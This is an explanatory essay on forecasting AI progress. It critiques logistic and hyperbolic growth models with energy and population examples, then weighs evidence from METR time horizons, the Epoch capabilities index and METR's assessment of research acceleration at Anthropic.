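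Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* puts software progress at about tenfold a year, with a wide margin of error, compared with the threefold assumed in earlier work. Faster progress from the same research effort means a higher r. Using a tenfold yearly gain (a continuous growth rate of 2.3) in the calculation for OpenAI raises r to 2.0, or to about 0.7 after dividing by three, so this correction alone does not bring it back above 1.

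Another doubt raised in the same article is that much of the measured progress may come from a few inventions that save more computing the larger the AI system is. In one set of experiments, switching from an older design to the Transformer, which underlies modern language models, made training 6.3 times as efficient at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much computing. If much of the past gain came from building larger systems, researchers with a fixed number of chips could not repeat it. The author now considers an explosion less likely but does not rule it out.

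In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the loop is already strong enough to keep AI speeding up without more staff or chips. They add up all the ways in which better software helps to produce further improvements. This total is equivalent to φ and has to exceed 1. By their rough calculation, this requires each one-point rise in an index of AI capabilities to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since the arrival of coding agents and is rising.

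That estimate relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, so it could easily be wrong by enough to change the answer. It also describes the loop at one moment. Cunningham and colleagues point out that φ can change, so growth could accelerate for a while and then slow when data, chips or human judgement run short. It could also cross the threshold later, as AI takes over more of the research.

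Most of these models measure how many AI researchers a laboratory can run, not how intelligent they are, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion. Ho and Whitfill observe that unlimited copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives improvements in number and in intelligence separate rates of return. Greater intelligence could make the loop much stronger, but nobody has a good measure of how many ordinary researchers a more intelligent one is worth.

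### Does an infinity discredit a model?

No real quantity can become infinite, and some economists reject any model in which one does. Sandberg quotes a 2007 paper by Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, who argue that in a plausible model, knowledge must not become infinite at any finite date in the future or have been zero at any finite date in the past. In the equation dA/dt = g·A^φ, the first condition rules out φ above 1 and the second rules out φ below 1, which leaves only exponential growth (φ = 1).

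Sandberg replies that a model does not have to hold forever to be useful. Newton's theory of gravity gives an infinite force between two point masses at zero distance, but it still predicts the orbits of planets. Near an infinity in a growth model, something missing from the model must take over. The model should therefore be judged by how well it fits the data before then.

Sandberg's argument is stronger, because the test would also exclude good models. If a child learns ten new words a week, there was a date in the past when the child knew no words. The second condition would rule out this model of the child's vocabulary, although it may fit well for a year. Exponential growth also fails if a model must hold forever, since it eventually exceeds any physical limit. It usually turns out to be the early part of a logistic curve.

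But the reply also makes these models much less exciting, because if a hyperbola stops applying at some unknown point before its infinity, the date of the infinity is not a forecast. World population left its hyperbola more than 50 years before the infinity, at fewer than 4 billion people, and its growth then slowed. Sandberg also quotes a paper by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who hold that a singularity foreshadows an abrupt change of regime. Population did change regime, but the formula had not indicated when the change would come or that it would be a slowdown.

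Ord defends hyperbolic models much as Sandberg does. A hyperbola might fit AI progress for only a short time and still describe an enormous range of abilities, because the curve climbs so far in its last stretch. In the table for φ = 1.5, growth from 1,024 to over a million takes less than a year. Whether real progress could follow the curve that far depends on what Ord calls the generation time, or how long an improvement in AI takes to help produce the next one.

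The equation assumes that every gain speeds up research immediately. In practice, researchers must first train and test each new system, and the equation leaves out this generation time. If each generation takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and a finite number of finite improvements cannot add up to infinity. Ord argues that growth can reach infinity only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

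A minimum generation time still allows very fast growth. If each generation took exactly a month and doubled the system's ability, that ability would grow 4,096-fold in a year. But the doubling time would then be constant, so growth would be exponential again.

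## How early can a levelling-off be seen?

A levelling-off usually becomes clear only when growth is about halfway to its ceiling, unless evidence besides the growth figures shows where the ceiling is. Modis argues that we can know much sooner, because any trend at its knee must already be within a factor of ten of its end. His argument uses the logistic curve, or S-curve, which grows almost exponentially at first, then slows and levels off.

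### The logistic curve

Suppose a rumour spreads through a village. At first, everyone who hears it finds plenty of people to tell, so the number who know it grows exponentially. Later, most of the people they meet have already heard it. The logistic equation describes this with an early growth rate, a, and a ceiling, M:

dP/dt = a·P·(1 − P/M)

Here P is the number of people who know the rumour. If p is the share of the ceiling reached so far (P/M), the growth rate at any moment is a·(1 − p). The solution is

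P = M/(1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))),

where t₀ is the date at which P reaches half the ceiling. The last column of the table compares this curve with the exponential that growth would have followed without a ceiling.

| Share of the ceiling | Early doubling times before (−) or after (+) the midpoint | Growth rate, as a share of its early value | Yearly gain, as a share of its peak | Exponential is higher by |
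|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3.2 | 90% | 36% | 11% |
| 13% | −2.7 | 87% | 45% | 15% |
| 21% | −1.9 | 79% | 67% | 27% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 79% | +1.9 | 21% | 67% | 373% |
| 90% | +3.2 | 10% | 36% | 900% |

The inflection point is at 50 per cent, where the yearly gain peaks. The upward bend is strongest at 21 per cent, where the second derivative is largest. *Shigellosis seasonality and transmission characteristics in different areas of China*, a study of dysentery outbreaks, uses the 21 per cent point to date the start of rapid spread each year.

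Stretching the axes moves neither point. Unlike an exponential, a logistic curve therefore has a bend that comes from the process rather than from how the chart is drawn. The 21 per cent point can be called the knee, but locating it requires knowing the ceiling or waiting until the yearly gains stop accelerating. On a logarithmic scale, the curve starts out almost straight and then bends downward, with no upward bend anywhere.

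### Modis's limits on the knee

Modis, in *There Will Be No Singularity*, gives the short version of his argument, and his 2012 chapter gives the long one. It has four steps:

1. Every exponential in the real world is the early part of a logistic curve.
2. At share p of the ceiling, the exponential is higher than the logistic by a factor of 1/(1 − p). At 13 per cent the gap is 15 per cent, which is hard to overlook. A trend that still looks exponential is therefore below 13 per cent of its ceiling.
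3. A process that has reached less than 10 per cent of its ceiling cannot have a serious impact on society. Modis compares it to a seedling that a rabbit can still eat.
4. A trend at its knee still looks exponential and has begun to have a serious impact. It is therefore at 10 to 13 per cent of its ceiling, and can grow only another 7- to 10-fold.

Nothing grows exponentially forever, but growth can slow without following a logistic curve. It may keep slowing without approaching any ceiling, or pick up again. Modis's best example is the total oil ever produced in the United States, which followed a logistic curve closely. After he wrote, shale drilling raised American output from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to more than 13 million.

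The 15 per cent gap is correct, but forecasters never see it because it is measured against an exponential with the true early growth rate, which they don't know. They instead fit an exponential to the data they have, and this removes most of the gap. For example, take six readings of a logistic process, one early doubling time apart, with the last at 13 per cent of the ceiling. The best-fitting straight line on a logarithmic scale is within 3 per cent of every reading. Similarly, an exponential fitted Modis's own oil data about as well as a logistic until 1951, when production had reached about 20 per cent of the ceiling.

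The 10 per cent floor is the weakest step in Modis's argument. Modis first used "knee" to mean the last point at which growth still looks exponential, but here uses it to mean the point at which growth begins to matter to people. A technology's impact depends on how much of it there is, and that amount need not be any particular share of its eventual ceiling. In 2000, at the height of the stock-market boom in Internet companies, roughly 400 million people were online, less than 7 per cent of the 6 billion online today.

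Two of Modis's own examples also fall below the floor. He puts the knee for oil in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses, at 7 per cent of the ceiling. One of his dates for the start of the population explosion puts that knee at 8 per cent. He acknowledges that a few centimetres of growth might seem enormous to a cell in the seedling's root, but dismisses this as the wrong point of view. The cell's point of view seems appropriate, though, for a claim about how technology affects the people living with it.

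Without the floor, the argument gives a minimum instead of a maximum. A trend that still looks exponential at 13 per cent of its ceiling can still grow more than sevenfold, and one at 0.1 per cent can grow a thousandfold.

Modis has also changed his estimates of the ceiling. In his 2006 review, he put the knee at 3 to 28 per cent of the ceiling and allowed for up to a hundredfold further growth. The 3 per cent came from computer chips, where he assumed the number of transistors could double five more times. In 2012 he assumed three more doublings, which moved the knee to 12.5 per cent and allowed less than eightfold growth. He based both ceilings on other people's expectations of when chips would stop improving. Intel's Poulson processor, which Modis cited as a sign of the slowdown, has 3.1 billion transistors, so the 2012 ceiling would be about 25 billion. Apple's M1 Max, a laptop chip from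 2021 that includes a graphics processor, has 57 billion.

### Why the ceiling is hard to see

If two processes both stand at 1 today and have the same early growth rate, but have ceilings of 10 and 100, the first is already at 10 per cent of its ceiling and the second is at 1 per cent.

| Early doubling times from now | Ceiling of 10 | Ceiling of 100 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
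| 1 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.08 | 3.88 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.71 | 7.48 | 8 |
| 4 | 6.40 | 13.9 | 16 |
| 5 | 7.80 | 24.4 | 32 |

After one early doubling time, the levels of the two processes differ by only 9 per cent, although one ceiling is ten times as high as the other. The gap becomes easy to see after three doubling times, when the process with the lower ceiling is almost halfway to it.

If the early growth rate is 40 per cent a year, the two processes are now growing at 36 and 39.6 per cent. Real growth rates vary from year to year by far more than this difference. The world's solar power capacity, for example, grew by between 28 and 75 per cent a year from 2005 to 2015, so a gap of under four percentage points would have been invisible.

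Fitted ceilings can therefore be far off. Modis fitted a logistic curve to world population in the twentieth century and got a ceiling of about 9 billion. When he used figures at fifty-year intervals since the time of Christ, which hide the recent slowdown, he got 1.75 trillion. He put the uncertainty in the larger figure at up to 75 per cent either way, but even its lower end is almost fifty times the smaller estimate. He did not rule out a population of that size, because new S-curves could follow the present one.

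Epidemiologists face the same problem when they try to predict how many people an outbreak will infect. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Zika fever in Brazil, found that estimates of the final number became stable only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. Because mosquitoes become scarce in May, the researchers reasoned that the turning point would probably come before then, and fixing its date improved the estimate.

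### Nuclear power levelled off and solar power did not

Nuclear power is a clear case of growth that levelled off. *Limits to growth in the renewable energy sector* (Hansen, Narbel and Aksnes, 2017) lists world nuclear capacity as 72 gigawatts in 1975, 133 in 1980 and 246 in 1985. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor.) Capacity reached 318 gigawatts in 1990, but only 350 in 2000 and 373 in 2012.

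The fitted ceiling is about 370 gigawatts, with the midpoint in 1982 or 1983. Yet capacity grew by 13 per cent a year from 1975 to 1980 and at the same rate from 1980 to 1985. Someone who looked only at these five-year figures would have seen steady exponential growth until capacity was two-thirds of the way to its ceiling. The slowdown could be seen earlier in reactor orders. American utilities ordered no reactors for about three decades after 1978, but those they had already ordered kept coming into service.

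Hansen and colleagues tested their method by fitting logistic curves to nuclear power and European hydropower using only data from before 1985. Both predicted ceilings were within 20 per cent of the real ones. But both technologies had passed their midpoints by 1985, so the test does not show that the method works early in a technology's growth.

They then applied it to solar power, using data up to 2015, when the world had 229 gigawatts. The fit gave a ceiling of 314 to 397 gigawatts. They expected combined wind and solar capacity to level off at about 1,600 gigawatts around 2030, or at 1,800 in their most optimistic scenario. *Renewable energy highlights 2026* (2026), from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), gives 2,397 gigawatts of solar and 1,291 of wind at the end of 2025. Solar capacity was by then at least six times the fitted ceiling. PV Tech's *IRENA*, a news report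 on the agency's statistics, puts the solar capacity added in 2025 at 510 gigawatts, so that one year's additions exceeded the ceiling.

The data already gave reason to doubt the fit, which put the midpoint of solar growth in 2013 or 2014. Yearly gains should have shrunk after that, but they rose from 38 gigawatts in 2013 to 40 in 2014 and 51 in 2015.

The physicist Kristoffer Rypdal objected to the statistics before the forecast had failed. *Can Limits to Growth in the Renewable Energy Sector be Inferred* (Rypdal, 2017) showed that adding a single year of data noticeably shifted the logistic fit for solar, because ordinary curve-fitting gives most weight to the largest and latest values. *Empirical growth models for the renewable energy sector* (Rypdal, 2018) fitted the logarithms of the data instead. For solar power, the fit kept improving as the assumed ceiling rose, so the best fit had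 no ceiling. Rypdal also found that deviations from the trend in wind power tended to last about four years, so nineteen yearly growth rates contain only about five independent pieces of evidence, too few to establish a decline.

Hansen and colleagues were right that growth was slowing. Solar capacity doubled about every two years between 1997 and 2015, and about every three years in the following decade. But a falling growth rate does not mean a ceiling is near. Rypdal got good fits from a curve that never levels off, even though its growth rate falls in inverse proportion to time.

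The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, also projected that solar growth would stall, though it did not fit logistic curves. In the main scenario of its 2018 outlook, annual solar additions declined until 2035, reaching just 90 gigawatts, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The agency says its scenarios explore possible futures and are not forecasts, but pv magazine's *IEA World Energy Outlook* (2018) points out that policymakers rely on them anyway.

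According to *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, by the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, the IEA raised its starting point every year to match the latest figures, then assumed that yearly additions would stay flat. Koomey suspected that the agency treated government policy as almost the only cause of growth, or that its model contained arbitrary limits on solar power. The cost of solar panels has fallen by 20 to 25 per cent with each doubling of total production. At that rate, adding 100 gigawatts a year for two decades to the roughly 500 then in place would have cut costs by 40 to 50 per cent, which should have increased demand.

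The IEA may eventually be right that yearly solar additions will level off. According to pv magazine, the 2025 outlook's scenario based on existing policies again shows them stalling, at about their 2024 level. The reason given this time is the difficulty of fitting so much solar power into electricity grids, which researchers can check before additions level off.

### Stacked S-curves

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve. In his reply to Modis, he argues that a new technology takes over when the old one nears its limit, so the broader measure keeps growing exponentially. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, then switched to transistors and later to integrated circuits, and computing per dollar rose throughout. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on the cost of reading DNA, likewise explains the long exponential trends in computing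 as the sum of many S-curves.

On this view, Modis's limit applies to one technology at a time. A chip design at 10 per cent of its ceiling may have only tenfold growth left, but its successor can provide another tenfold increase.

Modis answers that slow periods separate successive S-curves. This depends on how much the curves overlap. Suppose each technology has a ceiling ten times as high as the previous one's, and their midpoints come ten years apart. If each takes 9.5 years to climb from 10 to 90 per cent of its ceiling, the continuous growth rate of the total varies only between about 20 and 26 per cent a year. On a graph of real data, the total would look like a plain exponential. If each takes 4.8 years, the growth rate varies between 5 and 48 per cent, and the slow periods are obvious.

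Computer chips give Modis some support. In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) studied the number of transistors per square millimetre on the densest chips from Fairchild and Intel between 1959 and 2013. They found six waves. In each, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for at least three. However, they searched for steep rises followed by flat stretches, and the timing of one company's new products could also produce this pattern. The lulls did not stop progress, as the last wave levelled off at about half a million times the density of the first.

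Modis's forecasts did worse for the Internet. *The end of the internet rush* (Modis, 2005) declared the boom over and predicted that significant growth outside the United States and Europe would take a couple of decades. His 2012 chapter put the ceiling on Internet use at 72 per cent of the population in the United States, about 67 per cent in the European Union and 33 per cent everywhere else, at least until a new S-curve began. Weighted by population, these ceilings come to less than 40 per cent of the world. *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (ITU, 2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, puts the actual share at 74 per cent worldwide and 94 per cent in high-income countries.

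Modis also argues that a stack of S-curves forms a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. By his calculation, the individual curves last longest near the middle of the larger one and get shorter towards its end. He applied this to Microsoft Windows, where XP had gone longest without a successor and the next two versions lasted a little over half as long. He concluded that Windows was 69 to 80 per cent of the way to its ceiling and would reach it by the late 2020s. But Windows 10 then went more than six years without a successor, from 2015 to 2021, longer than Windows XP had.

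Estimating the larger ceiling is no easier than estimating the smaller ones. Burg and Ausubel fitted an S-curve to the midpoints of their six waves and projected that chip density might level off after one or two more. They called this a speculative leap, and six points are very few for such a fit. Kurzweil starts from the minimum matter and energy a calculation requires, and concludes that computing per dollar could still improve by a factor of trillions. His estimate does not depend on past growth, but engineers may run out of affordable ways to improve chips long before they reach this physical limit.

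## Has AI progress sped up, and how would one know?

AI progress sped up in 2024 on the two main measures. Progress at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, appears to have sped up again since late 2025. The evidence for the second speedup is weaker because it comes from a single company that keeps most of it secret. Both findings depend on measuring very different abilities on one scale, and the choice of scale can create or hide a change of pace.

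### Measuring AI by the length of the task

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, ranks tasks by how long they take skilled people. A system's task time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt each task. METR averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean.
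2. The AI system attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 per cent.

If h is the horizon and t is the length of a task, the fitted curve is

odds of success = (h/t)^β,

where β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a system with a four-hour horizon has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 per cent chance, of completing a one-hour task. Its horizon at 80 per cent success is therefore one hour.

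The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI system takes to do them. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A system's chance of success also varies among tasks as long as its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

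The next table gives horizons at 50 per cent success. The figures up to 2025 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated them with a larger set of tasks.

| Model | Released | Task time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
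| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a work week | – |

The last row comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information for that figure and for a current doubling time of about 3.6 months. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. With the larger set of tasks, METR again found seven months for the whole period, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

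Even people close to the work underestimated the change. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast of how long a task, measured in human working hours, AI could complete by the end of that year. The seven-month doubling trend pointed to a little under 20 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed 24, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40, a full work week. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was already halfway to 24 hours.

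Long horizons are hard to measure. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. In May 2026 it warned that measured horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) therefore updated the evaluation in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one of these, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

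The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Plausible errors in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. Multiplying all the horizons by the same number raises or lowers the line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope, which determines the doubling time. An error that grew with task length would change the slope. That could happen if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

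### Combining many tests into one index

Most AI tests become useless within a few years, because early models score almost nothing and later ones score almost full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 tests into one scale, which is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their equation is

score = σ(α·(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is a logistic curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the test's difficulty. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests.

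The researchers fitted 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes to 1,324 scores. They fixed two of these numbers to set the scale's zero and unit, and estimated the other 253. The equation contains no dates, so it does not force capability to rise steadily. The best models still gained about 0.55 units a year.

A steady gain on this index corresponds to exponential growth in the task time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that

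horizon in minutes ≈ e^(3.69·C − 4.58),

so each 0.19 units doubles the horizon. "Twice as fast" on the index means twice as many points a year, or half the doubling time for the horizon.

They also tested how soon such an index would show a change of pace. They simulated test scores in which progress suddenly became two, four or eight times as fast, then used segmented regression to look for the break. With a moderate amount of noise, the method caught a doubling of pace within two to three months if every model sped up. Raising the noise from half to four times the moderate level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The size of the speed-up made little difference to detection time.

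When the simulated pace never changed, the method still reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would raise a prior probability of 50 per cent to only 72 per cent (1/1.38).

### The change of pace in 2024

In real scores, Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024. The best models gained 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 afterwards, a 1.95-fold speed-up that fell just short of the twofold threshold they had set for raising an alarm. Their formula converts these rates to horizon doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months, close to METR's figures for the whole period and for the models since 2024, respectively.

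This agreement is better evidence than either series alone, because the two groups used different tests. The usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. But OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break, so either the estimated date is imprecise or something else had already raised the pace.

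The time-horizon axis may have exaggerated the change. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

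The best models crossed this easy stretch at about the time of the supposed break. The horizon rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4o to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet nine months later, doubling every 2.7 months. Some of that speed probably came from the unevenness of the axis. But the stretch ended at 30 minutes, and the horizon kept doubling every few months in the range where Fithian found the axis nearly even.

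*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the broader objection that no measure of AI has a unit that always means the same amount of extra ability, the way a degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra warmth. "AI is accelerating" can therefore be true on one measure and false on another. The measurements are still meaningful, but they support only specific claims such as "the length of task that AI can complete now doubles faster", which matters if we care about long tasks.

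Revenue has a clearer unit of measurement. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. Its doubling time fell from about seven months to four. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose, as in the earlier example of the two types of robot.

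### Rising acceleration or an S-curve?

Two papers looked for more than a single change of pace and reached opposite views. *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) proposes that AI capability is growing faster than exponentially and offers a test based on the third derivative of capability. A positive third derivative, which Orban calls a jolt, means that acceleration is itself rising.

A positive third derivative cannot distinguish faster-than-exponential growth from ordinary exponential growth. For C = e^(kt), it is k³·e^(kt), which is always positive. It is also positive for C = t³, where each doubling takes 26 per cent longer than the one before. Orban acknowledges that a jolt does not guarantee shrinking doubling times. Those require the growth rate C′/C to rise, which means

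C·C″ > (C′)².

Estimating a third derivative also amplifies errors. The simplest estimate combines four neighbouring measurements with weights of 1, −3, 3 and −1, which makes the random error about 4.5 times that of one measurement. Orban smooths the data, then fits a flexible curve, such as a spline or a high-degree polynomial. The number of parameters varies, but even a cubic, the simplest polynomial with a nonzero third derivative, has four.

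Orban tried the detector only on simulated data. When there was little noise, it caught 95 per cent of jolts and gave false alarms in 5 per cent of cases. When there was a lot, it caught 85 per cent and gave false alarms in 15 per cent. These results show that the detector can recognise the patterns Orban simulated, but they provide no evidence about AI. Orban says a real test must wait for suitable data.

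In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to real data, METR's horizons for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve had three parameters (a ceiling, a rate and a date), and the fit put its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published the paper.

They then tried a model with six parameters. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning:

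horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning).

Each S-curve has its own rate and inflection date. The base curve's inflection point was in November 2024, and the reasoning curve's was projected for 6 June 2026. The model stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

| Model | Fitted parameters | Mean squared error, in minutes² |
|---|---|---|
| METR's exponential | 2 | 340 |
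| One logistic curve | 3 | 27 |
| Two logistic curves multiplied | 6 | 204 |
| Two exponentials combined the same way | 6 | 2,875 |
| Two flexible splines combined the same way | 14 | 512 |

The errors mostly reflect how the researchers fitted each curve. The combined exponentials become METR's single exponential when γ₂ is zero, so their error could not be larger if both were fitted by the same rule. Their error is more than eight times as large because METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues fitted the success rates on individual tasks. Only the single logistic curve was fitted to minimise the error in the table, a rule that gives most weight to the latest and largest values, as in the solar forecast that Rypdal criticised. Ge and colleagues say the comparison is unfair.

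Later models have exceeded both S-curves. METR's original estimates were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released in August, so a logistic curve with its midpoint between them in June would level off at just under four hours, about a tenth of a work week. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4.8 hours on the same tasks, although its confidence interval extended well below that ceiling. The whole interval for Opus 4.6 is above the ceiling.

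The six-parameter model predicted that the horizon would fall below METR's seven-month exponential in the second half of 2026. The exponential predicted less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and GPT-6 Astra reached about 40. The exact ratio is uncertain because the set of tasks changed, but the new tasks would have to overstate the horizon more than twofold for the exponential to be right, and by even more for the six-parameter model to be right.

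Ge and colleagues also proved that if several technologies follow S-curves that multiply together, and all are improving from the start, overall growth is almost exponential at first and slows as each technology levels off. In this simplified version, the percentage growth rate never rises. The measured rate did rise in 2024, and the fitted model can allow for that only because it adds the reasoning term when reasoning models appear. It is still true, as they argue more generally, that exponential growth will end if developers stop finding new sources of improvement, but they could not determine from the fit when that would happen.

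Early in 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* gave a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. It argued that companies had sped up progress by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning. Its author expected doubling times to return to seven months in 2026 or 2027, once that training used a large share of computing power. The 3.6-month doubling time from November does not yet show this slowdown.

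### METR's findings inside Anthropic

A change can be visible in a company's unreleased models before the public sees it. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined test scores, computing use, staff numbers and records of how the company used AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

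METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, but thought that other causes had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. On it, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so at the low end the choice of method adds more uncertainty than random error does.

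When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up was only 1.4 times. METR gave two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the later rise looks too steep and the real speed-up is smaller than 1.9 times. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do.

In a summary of METR's findings, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further in the next year. But outsiders cannot check much of the case, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR could still disclose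 its main conclusions and say that evidence had been redacted. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the question.

A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), concluded that the models Anthropic had in mid-July may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

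People dispute whether the scores show a faster pace or a single jump. In early 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models more capable than its Opus line, which may have caused such a jump. A jump raises scores once without changing how fast they rise afterward. But a straight line fitted to a year of data with a jump in the middle will be steeper than the true slope before or after the jump.

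In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump, but that the unreleased models' scores rule this out because they kept rising faster afterwards. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. On that reading, the pace increased, but by less than METR's central estimate.

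METR's public time-horizon data, in which the first speed-up was easy to see, do not clearly show a second. Under the conversion formula from Ho and colleagues, a 40-hour horizon corresponds to an index value of 3.35. GPT-5 had 2.65 in August 2025. The best models would reach 3.35 in November 2026 at the long-run rate of 0.55 units a year, or in August 2026 at the faster rate measured after April 2024. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is therefore about what the 2025 trends already implied. The conversion is rough for horizons this long, and a public OpenAI model is weak evidence about unreleased models at Anthropic.

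### What the AI Futures Project inferred

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treated METR's assessment as a reason to expect much faster progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI is making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The figure can be reproduced by adding 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 in the index, or 0.72, to 1. Applying the same 80 per cent to METR's wider range gives 1.24 to 2.6 times.

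This is about five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. It was also unlikely under the group's own forecasting model. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version had put the probability of a 1.7-times speed-up by November 2026 below 4 per cent.

Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast takes more than making researchers 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on computing power. If labour has a weight of one-third and computing two-thirds, as in the earlier calculation for OpenAI, researchers would have to become about five times as productive (1.7³ ≈ 4.9).

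The group then estimated when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. It calls AI that reaches this point a superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI helps them, assuming exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
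| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit of each extra index point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

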